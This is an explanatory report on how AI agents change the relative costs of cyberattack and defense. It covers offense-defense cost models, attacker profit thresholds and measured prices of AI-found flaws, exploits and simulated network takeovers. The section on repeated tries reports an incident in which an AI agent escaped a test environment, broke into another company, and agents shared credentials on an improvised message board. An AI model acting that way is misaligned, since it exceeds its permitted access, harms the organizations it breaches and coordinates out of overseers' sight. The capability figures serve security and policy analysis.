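# How AI changes the costs of cyberattack and defense

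## What does it mean to say that attack is cheaper than defense?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or steal from a computer system without permission. Cyber defense means preventing attacks and limiting the harm from those that succeed. Both have long depended on specialists, who are scarce and expensive. AI agents are AI models that use software tools over many steps to pursue a goal with little human direction. They can now do a good part of an attacker's work by finding errors in software, writing programs that exploit them, and running parts of an intrusion. Defenders use agents too, but repairing software, watching networks and recovering from break-ins still take a lot of human labor. This difference is the basis for the common claim that AI has made attack cheaper than defense.

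The usual evidence for the claim compares two sums of money. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits for Microsoft Windows for $15,700, or about $2,000 each (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage, and a vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its configuration that could let an attacker do something forbidden. In July IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, about 2,500 times the cost of one of those exploits.

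The $2,000 covers only part of the cost of an attack. Each of these exploits works only for someone who already has ordinary user access to the machine, and it gives that person full control. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and escaping detection all cost extra. The $4.99 million is an average over organizations that had suffered a breach, so it excludes attacks that failed. Better numbers would fix both problems, but a larger one would remain, because the comparison sets the attacker's cost against the victim's damage and omits the cost of prevention. If a free update would have kept the attacker out, defense was cheap even if the breach was expensive.

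Physical crime can also do far more damage than the criminal gains. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a survey of what was known at the start of 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues mention a thief who strips copper wire from a railway signaling system, earning a little cash and leaving damage that costs tens of thousands to repair. The theft is wasteful, but that doesn't tell us whether a fence to prevent it would have cost more than the thief's bolt cutters.

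### Damage, budgets and the next attack

People who say attack is cheaper than defense may be comparing the cost of an attack with the damage it does, with everything defenders spend, or with the cost of stopping one more attack.

Comparing the cost of an attack with the damage it does shows how much harm an attacker can cause for a given sum. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the criminal's revenue from the victim's direct losses, from indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and from the costs of defense. They found that criminal revenue was in practice significantly lower than direct losses. Some of the harm is also an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the party who chose the weak security. For example, the owner of a poorly protected computer may never notice that criminals use it to send spam to strangers. Governments need damage figures to decide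 how seriously to take cybercrime, but the figures are of little use to a criminal, who cares about revenue. A firm choosing its defenses also needs to know what they cost and how well they work.

A different ratio, based on total defensive spending, is even more lopsided. In 2010, a third of all spam came from one network of hijacked computers, which earned its operators about $2.7 million, according to Anderson and colleagues, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. For security of all kinds, the research firm Gartner forecasts worldwide spending of $247.5 billion in 2026, as Software Strategies Blog reports.

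These budgets measure the burden that the threat of attack places on defenders, but they are a poor guide to who is winning. Almost every organization has to defend itself and few people attack, so defensive spending would be the larger sum even if nearly all attacks failed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a Georgetown University researcher's review of the arguments on both sides, points out that a large budget may be a source of strength. Defenders can also overspend. Anderson and colleagues thought that the world spent too much on spam filters and too little on arresting spammers. The cost of attacking, the other half of the ratio, is barely known. Lohn notes that published estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of a million.

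The cost of one more attack against the cost of stopping it is the comparison that bears on whether cheaper attacks leave defenders worse off. It defines the offense-defense balance: how much a defender must spend to offset an extra dollar spent by an attacker. Let *L* be the expected loss when attackers spend *A* and defenders spend *D*. More attack spending raises *L* and more defense spending lowers it. The balance is the extra *D* that holds *L* steady when *A* rises by a dollar:

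*dD/dA* = −(∂*L*/∂*A*) / (∂*L*/∂*D*)

A value of 3 means that the defender must spend three dollars to cancel one dollar of the attacker's spending, so the balance favors offense. A value of 0.2 favors defense, even if a successful attack does millions of dollars in damage. Writers often use "balance" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, calls it the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, without specifying what to measure.

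Attackers have a large advantage when they send false reports of software flaws. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but wrong report in seconds, while a human expert may need hours or days to review each one. The paper also cites research on malicious code hidden in proposed software fixes, which put the cost of attacking at about a thousandth of the cost of defending.

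Attack is not always cheaper than defense. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017), Slayton estimated that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran. The expensive part was learning how the centrifuges worked, because much of that knowledge was in engineers' heads and not on any computer. Slayton concludes that the balance between attack and defense can be judged only for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

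Whether attack is cheaper than defense also depends on the scale considered. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* lists five levels, from a single system facing a single threat up to cyberspace as a whole. An attacker who might lose money using a $2,000 exploit against one well-maintained network could make a large profit using it against ten thousand neglected ones. For defenders, a software maker writes a fix once, but every customer has to install it.

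### The steps of an attack and the tasks of defense

An attacker who wants money starts by choosing a target, perhaps by scanning the internet for organizations that run vulnerable software or by looking for a firm that can pay. The attacker then gets in through an exploit, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The first machine seldom holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker moves through the network, gaining more access rights and looking for important data. The Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built belong to this stage. To make money, the attacker often encrypts the victim's files and demands a ransom, or threatens to publish their contents. Spies and saboteurs go through much the same stages for other purposes. Because the stages depend on one another and some recur, one slow stage keeps the whole campaign slow, as Lohn observes. By the same logic, a single expensive stage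 is enough to keep the total cost high.

Defenders work continuously to find and fix flaws, mostly before any attacker appears. Remediation is the whole process of removing a flaw, from confirming it to writing, testing and installing the fix. The software's maker usually writes the fix, or patch, and each organization that runs the software installs it. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system. Enterprises typically take 30 to 60 days to complete a patch cycle, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a statement by CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of the EU institutions.

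The patch gap matters because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what changed, and work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. All the exploits in Anthropic's experiment targeted N-days. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

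Since some attackers will get in anyway, defenders also watch their networks. They collect records of activity, and analysts sort the alarms that matter from the many that do not. When an alarm is real, defenders may disconnect machines and close accounts. Afterward, they restore data and rebuild whatever the attacker touched.

AI can shorten attackers' work more than defenders' work. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) judges that AI can let attackers scout targets, search for flaws and deceive employees in fewer steps and less time. Defenders' work is harder to shorten because monitoring, checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches involve several teams, and a careless change can break the systems they protect.

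### Advantages on each side

People argued about whether attack is easier than defense long before AI agents existed. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from the literature.

| Advantages of defense | Advantages of offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers must cross | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can limit damage in advance, for example with backups | Attackers choose whom to strike |
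| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can install as much computing power as they can afford | Attackers choose their goals, and defenders must guard against all of them |
| Attackers must get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders must keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
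| Attackers risk retaliation or arrest | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses in many places |
| Attack is illegitimate almost everywhere | Defenders rely on shared components and suppliers |

An attacker must get past every layer of defense for an attempt to work, but needs only one attempt to work. If each of *k* layers lets through a fraction *q* of attempts, one attempt succeeds with probability *p* = *q*^*k*, and at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four layers and each stops nine attempts in ten. A single attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting in. A fifth layer of the same quality cuts that to just under 10 percent, and ten times as many attempts bring it back to 63 percent. Which side has the advantage in this example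 depends on whether the fifth layer costs the defender more than the 90,000 extra attempts cost the attacker.

In practice, attack attempts and layers of defense are not fully independent. A failed attempt can warn the defender, and a single flaw sometimes lets an attacker bypass every layer at once. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, for example, exposed private data on servers that had to be open to the public.

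An attacker with weaker tools can still succeed because it needs only one way in. Lohn imagines a defending agent that closes a million possible ways in and an inferior attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If the defender missed any of those thousand, the attacker has an opening. The argument depends on both agents drawing at random from a large pool of possible ways in. If the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker loses this advantage.

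Attackers can choose when and whom to attack, so they can wait for a newly published flaw, or pass over a well-defended bank for a hospital that is behind on its updates. AI agents could help them choose targets more precisely, though Lohn doubts that agents would improve much on today's automatic scans. He sees more room for improvement in how fast defenders install fixes, because attackers already move quickly. But defenders can't restart their systems at will, and a bad update can cause as much disruption as an attack, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024 when it grounded airlines. The table lists both problems on the offensive side. Faster tools help attackers more than defenders when approval procedures limit how quickly defenders can install fixes.

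Defenders have a natural advantage in knowing their own systems, but many waste it. Large networks produce more records than people can read, and small firms have nobody on duty at night. An AI agent that reliably investigated alerts would help with both problems. Defenders can also run a large model on the same network as their data, whereas an intruder who sends gigabytes of it to an outside model risks being detected. This advantage doesn't extend to openly published software, which anyone can study on their own machines.

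Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense, and he calls his assessments preliminary. He wrote when AI tools still made frequent errors without human supervision. The Anthropic experiment shows that this premise is out of date, at least for exploit writing.

### What an agent changes

In Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet, skilled labor was the main cost for both sides: people who could find zero-days, people who could run and protect systems, and nuclear engineers. Attackers could not quickly hire more of these people. According to Xiao and colleagues, the shortage of experts slowed exploit writing more than any other step, and defenders could rely on that delay while they installed patches.

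Agents let attackers buy some of this expertise by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. An attacker can run a hundred copies of an agent by paying for more tokens, and the copies can work without rest. An attacker who uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, does not even need an account with an AI company. The number of attempts then depends far more on the attacker's budget than on how many experts the attacker can recruit.

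Even an unreliable agent can be useful to an attacker. The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate per attempt, which is the chance that one attempt against one target succeeds. A hypothetical agent that costs $20 per attempt and fails 99 times in 100 would cost $2,000 per success on average. Defenders cannot disregard failures in the same way. CERT-EU writes that attackers "need only one working exploit and face no quality-control burden", while defenders have to check every finding and repair each real flaw correctly.

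Defenders can buy the same labor, and some of them need it more. Lohn expects that widely available expert-level AI would let small organizations protect themselves about as well as the best-defended companies do now, and *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that defense has more to gain from automation than offense. But *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the most capable models take a lot of computation to run. Defenders may be unable to afford to run them on everything they have to protect, while an attacker pays to run them only on the part under attack.

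*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set attacking and defending agents against each other in live hacking contests. When a defense counted as successful only if the service also kept running, there was no statistically significant difference between the attackers' rate of getting in and the defenders' success rate. The paper describes this as near-parity, which is somewhat generous because a test can miss a real difference. The contests also measured success rather than cost, and the defenders did not have to install patches in stages or deal with conflicting software, two of the things that make defense expensive in an ordinary firm.

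## When is a target worth attacking?

An attacker who wants money has a reason to try a target when the expected gain exceeds the cost of trying. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it succeeds, it pays on average when

*pG* > *c*

Dividing by *p* puts the same condition in terms of cost per success: the attack pays when *c*/*p* is less than *G*.

A defender can rearrange the condition to see how good its defenses have to be. If they block a share *b* of attempts and all the others succeed, then *p* = 1 − *b*, and attacking stops paying when

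*b* > 1 − *c*/*G*

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold in a model whose players copy the strategies that earn the most. In one simulation, an attack costs 45 percent of what a successful attack earns, so the threshold is a 55 percent block rate. Defenses block only 50 percent of attacks, and attacking strategies come to dominate.

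### A worked example

A human specialist and an AI agent are each considering an attack on a mid-sized firm. A successful attacker would gain $10,000. All figures in this example are illustrative, and the next section gives measured prices.

| Illustrative figures | Human attacker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $5,000 | $85 |
| Success rate per attempt | 20% | 5% |
| Expected gain per attempt | $2,000 | $500 |
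| Expected profit per attempt | −$3,000 | $415 |
| Cost per success | $25,000 | $1,700 |
| Block rate needed to deter | 50% | 99.15% |

The agent succeeds a quarter as often as the human but costs a fifty-ninth as much, so its attacks make money while the human's lose it. The firm needs to stop 50 percent of the human's attempts to make them unprofitable, and it stops 80 percent. It stops 95 percent of the agent's attempts, but those remain profitable unless fewer than one in 117 gets through.

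Blocking more attempts would make the agent's attack unprofitable, but so would raising the cost of each attempt above $500 or reducing what a success brings in below $1,700. The attacker's calculation doesn't include the firm's loss from a successful attack, which is $400,000 in this example. Each attempt by the agent costs the firm $20,000 on average and earns the attacker an expected profit of $415.

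The threshold assumes that attempts fail only because of the firm's defenses, but agents also fail through their own mistakes. If this agent would fail half the time against a firm with no defenses, the block rate needed to deter an attack would still be 98.3 percent, so the agent's mistakes help the firm only slightly.

The cost of an attempt should include every part of the attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into money, and argues that the second is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and forwards the money in an irreversible form. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so mules are scarcer than passwords. That would explain reports that stolen bank credentials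 sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. In the example, such costs would eliminate the agent's profit if they reached $415 per attempt.

Attackers also decide how much to spend on each attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) raised one model's budget per hacking challenge from $0.80 to $2.10. The model's success rate rose from 76 to 86 percent, and its cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45. The extra spending makes sense for an attacker with few targets and a lot to gain from each.

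### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. If the tries are independent, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* gives a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries when *p* = 0.1. The agent in the example needs 14 tries, which cost $1,190 in total, for a better than even chance of getting into the firm. The human needs only four, but they cost $20,000.

Defenders may notice the failures. Suppose that after each failed try there is a chance *d* that the defender detects it and ends the campaign. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability *p*, or fails without being noticed, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and is then back at the start. The chance of eventual success, *S*, therefore satisfies *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives

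*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

For *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.2, *S* is 21 percent. Without detection, an agent that could try forever would be certain to get in, so a one-in-five chance of catching each failure cuts its chance of success from 100 percent to 21 percent.

Detection reduces the number of tries but doesn't deter the attacker, because each try still has an expected profit of $415. The average campaign now lasts about four tries and earns about $1,730 in all. To deter the attacker, detection would have to do further harm, such as leading to an arrest or the loss of equipment the attacker paid to set up. Each try in the example has a 19 percent chance of ending in detection, so that harm would have to be equivalent to losing about $2,200 per detection, on average.

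Detection matters even less if the attacker returns under a new identity. If the firm has changed nothing, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of success within three campaigns and a 90 percent chance within ten. The firm gets lasting protection only if it uses what it learned to close the attacker's way in, which lowers *p* for every later attempt.

All these formulas treat tries as independent, but real tries rarely are, because many fail for the same reason. Suppose one firm in ten has the flaw an agent knows how to exploit. A single try at a randomly chosen firm succeeds 10 percent of the time. Ten tries at that firm also succeed 10 percent of the time, not the 65 percent expected if tries were independent, because every try fails at a firm without the flaw. An attacker in this position does better to try ten firms once each.

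Learning has the opposite effect, because a failed attempt can make the next one more likely to work. *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 essay on the economics of AI attacks, gives an example from July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Most of its 17,600 recorded actions achieved nothing, but one flaw let it read code that revealed a second flaw. Agents in the same incident left credentials and techniques for one another on an improvised message board, and a later run picked them up.

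The essay argues that the number of tries an attacker can afford has become the most important term in the calculation, unless the attack includes a step the agent can never get past. Its example is a government test in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed all 41 times to reach the most serious kind of exploit, one that runs code of the attacker's choosing. The essay calls this a wall, but 41 failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence and if the tries were independent. That rate would cover only one step of an attack, but an attacker can overcome a low success rate at a single step with many cheap tries.

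### Why most people escaped

Long before AI agents, researchers wondered why cybercrime did not do more harm. Most internet users neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims in any year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) explained this by dividing attacks into two kinds. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly rises with the number of people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

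Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each person could reach 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer. Personal attention raises the success rate, but not nearly enough to make up for reaching so few people. In one experiment, tailored phishing emails fooled 72 percent of people, 4.5 times the 16 percent fooled by generic ones.

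The targeted attacker therefore has to pick victims worth far more than average, which is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can identify them. Wealth is concentrated in this way. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth. Nearly everyone else sees only mass-produced attacks.

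Florêncio and Herley took the argument further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attack on a whole population has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that would work on a particular person fail that test. If someone's password is their dog's name, an attacker who learned the name might well get into their bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Security advice often overlooks this and treats a person as only as safe as their weakest point.

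An AI agent uses new tokens for every target, so in Herley's terms it is still a targeted attacker. But it lowers the value at which a target is worth attacking, from $25,000 to $1,700 in the example. The number of targets this adds depends on how value is distributed. If the number of targets worth more than a given sum is inversely proportional to that sum, a simple case of the concentrated distributions Herley had in mind, about 15 times as many targets are worth attacking as before. A model that can read a person's public posts and look at the photographs may also find the dog's name cheaply.

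Attackers still have to find the worthwhile targets. In his later paper, Herley treats this as a classification problem, like screening for a rare disease. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 could be successfully attacked and would yield the $10,000. The human attacker, at $5,000 a try, needs at least even odds that a chosen firm is one of them. That requires a visible sign about 10,000 times as common among such firms as among the rest. The agent can make money with a one-in-117 chance, so it needs a sign only about 86 times as common.

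Even that accuracy is hard to reach. After decades of work, mammograms flag women who have cancer at only about 14 times the rate of women who don't. Cheap attempts make it easier to choose targets profitably, but when good targets are this rare, the attacker still spends most of the money on bad ones.

### The work-averse attacker

Attackers are selective about flaws as well as victims. Earlier research found that mass attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes this to the large amount of upfront work needed to write a new exploit, when continuing to use an old one takes little effort.

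In one model, a fraction *θ* of *N* systems has the flaw that an attacker exploits, and owners install the fix at a rate *λ*. The number of systems still vulnerable after time *t* is *Nθe*^(−*λt*). If 90 percent of the vulnerable systems get the fix within six months, half are still vulnerable after about 54 days. The attacker can keep making money from the old exploit during that time, and has little reason to pay for a new one until few vulnerable systems are left.

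The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to exploit new ones. Allodi and colleagues found support for all three predictions in two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it.

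AI agents reduce the fixed cost on which this model depends. In Anthropic's experiment, a working Windows exploit cost about $2,000. At that price, it makes sense for attackers to replace an old exploit much sooner. The prediction of one vulnerability per version should hold up better, because a second exploit for the same version reaches the same machines as the first. However little it costs, it adds almost nothing unless defenders have found a way to block the first.

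### Small programs and personal ransoms

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the fixed cost at the center of what they call a toy model of the attacker's economics:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit)

The fixed cost of developing an attack forces attackers to work at scale. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers concentrate on popular software and leave the rest alone. Working at scale also means treating all victims alike. Ransomware suits this approach because almost everyone wants their encrypted files back. Human labor was too expensive for attackers to tailor attacks to millions of people, so they had to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on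 a few.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change each term of the formula. A model that finds easy flaws cheaply makes programs with few users worth attacking. A model can also read a victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to protect, which raises the profit per victim.

They tested the second idea on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than about 40 cents and nobody had to be paid to weed out the false alarms. Those were 2025 prices, which they argued would keep falling.

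If an exploit costs *F* to develop and the attacker uses it on *N* targets, the expected profit is *N*(*pG* − *c*) − *F*. In the example, *pG* − *c* is $415 per attempt, so an exploit that costs $100,000 has to be used on 241 similar firms to pay for itself, while one that costs $2,000 needs only five. Software that only a few dozen firms use therefore becomes worth attacking when the cost of developing an exploit falls from $100,000 to $2,000.

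Carlini and colleagues also argue that the unreliability of language models matters little here. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, they say, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that agents need not be expert hackers to be effective attackers. Both claims are right when attempts are cheap relative to the gain. But the attacker pays for failed attempts too, so profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue. In the example, a 10 percent fall in the success rate cuts the agent's profit by 12 percent, and it would take an 83 percent fall to eliminate the profit.

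### Did scarce labor protect weak organizations?

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. Such organizations are common. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Yet most such firms escape serious attacks. Murphy and Stone conclude that attackers had far too few skilled people to attack all the vulnerable targets.

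The need for human labor could have protected these firms in two ways. Some, like the firm in the example, were not worth a human attacker's effort. Others would have been profitable to attack, but attackers had limited working hours and spent them on richer victims. An attacker with enough AI agents can attack the richer victims and still get to this second group, so these firms lose their protection even if the cost of an attempt stays the same.

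Murphy and Stone also give weight to the fear of prosecution. Investigators identify attackers partly through human habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they keep. Agents would leave fewer of these traces, which would lower the expected penalty for being detected in the earlier calculation. They would also let people attack who lack the skills today, and some of these new attackers may be willing to accept a smaller profit.

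They consider one rival explanation, that attackers held back on purpose to avoid provoking governments. They reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterward that it had not meant to cause the widespread shortages that followed. This is a reason to doubt that restraint will last, but it is weaker evidence about how much attackers held back in the past.

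One way to check the labor argument is to count the flaws that attackers left unused. About 4,000 of the software vulnerabilities published in 2025 were rated critical. That year, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added about 240 entries to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. This ratio of about 17 to 1 is what one would expect if attackers had far more useful flaws than time to use them.

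The two numbers cover different sets of flaws, however. CISA's catalog includes older flaws and some with lower ratings, so the share of 2025's critical flaws that attackers used that year is probably smaller than one in 17. But the catalog leaves out exploitation that nobody noticed or could confirm, which would make the true share larger.

Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers use vary widely. Allodi and colleagues cite 100 in 50,000, or 0.2 percent. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) reports follow-up studies that put the figure at about 15 percent. Much depends on whether a flaw counts as used after a few dozen attacks or only after thousands. The same article reports that, for most types of software, the top 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of attacks.

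Even if the gap is accurate, it could have other explanations. Severity ratings describe what a flaw would let an attacker do, and Allodi and colleagues note that they correlate poorly with actual attacks. A critical flaw in a program that hardly anyone runs is worth little to an attacker. Many other flaws are redundant because attackers already have a working exploit for the same software, or a stolen password that gets them in without one. And if attackers have trouble turning access into money, as Herley argues, more ways to get access would not help them much.

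These explanations lead to different expectations now that exploits take little labor to write. If labor was the main limit, attackers should start using many more flaws each year, with much of the growth in software that has few users. If most unused flaws were redundant or worthless, the number should rise much less, though attackers may exploit the flaws they do use sooner. The 2025 count can't show which explanation is right, because it predates the jump in exploit writing that Anthropic measured in 2026. It is most useful as a baseline for later years.

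## What does an attack run by AI cost?

Researchers have measured the cost of using AI agents for three kinds of attack work: finding flaws, writing exploits, and taking over a network from a foothold inside it. Most of their figures cover only the tokens an agent used. An attacker also pays for runs that fail, and some of the best-known prices leave those out.

### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The researchers gave Mythos Preview the source code, assigned each run a different file and asked it to find a vulnerability. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The search also produced several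 dozen other findings.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker who wanted a flaw this serious would have had to pay for the failed runs too. One run in 1,000 succeeded, and each run cost just under $20, so the cost per success was nearly $20,000.

Even that estimate is rough, because it rests on a single success. If every run had the same chance of success, a 95 percent confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $3,600 to almost $800,000. An attacker who could use the lesser findings would pay only a few hundred dollars for each.

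The team also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, and found several important flaws. They think the one they describe in detail would be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not gain access to it. An attacker who wants access has to find a flaw that allows it and then pay for an exploit.

These prices also depend on the model being good enough. If it can't identify how a flaw works, more runs raise the cost without helping. The programmer antirez tried weaker models on the OpenBSD flaw and found that they flagged suspicious code but didn't identify how two errors combined to cause the crash. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than computing power.

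### Writing exploits

An agent can repeatedly write and test exploits on the attacker's own machine, so failed attempts cost little beyond tokens. Heelan had agents work this way in January 2026 for *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He gave them a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and six tasks with different goals and protections. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 solved all six tasks.

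A run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30 if it used its full budget of 30 million tokens. On the hardest task, GPT-5.2's successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents on that task at once, so he estimates the total cost was closer to $150.

The JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, and Heelan could not say whether agents would be able to exploit them. Five months later, Xiao and colleagues tested six models on 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. One model, Mythos Preview, used 14 of the fixes to trigger crashes in the unpatched version, which shows that it had located the flaws. It then built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

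No other model in the test built more than two. The tests ran the engine by itself, so an attack on someone browsing the web would also have to get past the browser's other protections. Carlini and colleagues report an even larger jump on an earlier set of Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.

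Windows was harder because the models had to work from compiled programs without source code. Xiao and colleagues gave each model three tries at each of 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200, or $120 per flaw. It also built eight full exploits for about $2,000 each, 16 times the cost of a crash. Opus 4.8 triggered crashes with 15 flaws but built no full exploit, so its cost per exploit can't be calculated from this experiment.

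Human experts used to take much longer to write exploits. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. The malicious program WannaCry spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. These calendar times may overstate the labor, because they may include weeks when nobody was working on an exploit. A better comparison comes from professional testers, who told Carlini and colleagues that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

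### Taking over a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated networks for agents to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A newer version did better a month later (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In July, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to finish, in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

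| Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs finished | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The average number of steps completed overstates how close the weaker models are to finishing the attack, because the later steps take longer. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on models released before Mythos Preview, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimates an expert would need for the whole attack.

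AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, a run of that length costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. None of these models finished the attack, so the figures are costs per attempt. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. At that rate, a completed attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $180. It would cost more at a lower success rate, and the model may not be able to finish the attack at all.

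AISI compared the costs of two pairs of models on short tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Because no attempts failed, the cost per attempt is also the cost per success. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore save money by using an open-weight model for the easier parts of an attack and a stronger model for the rest.

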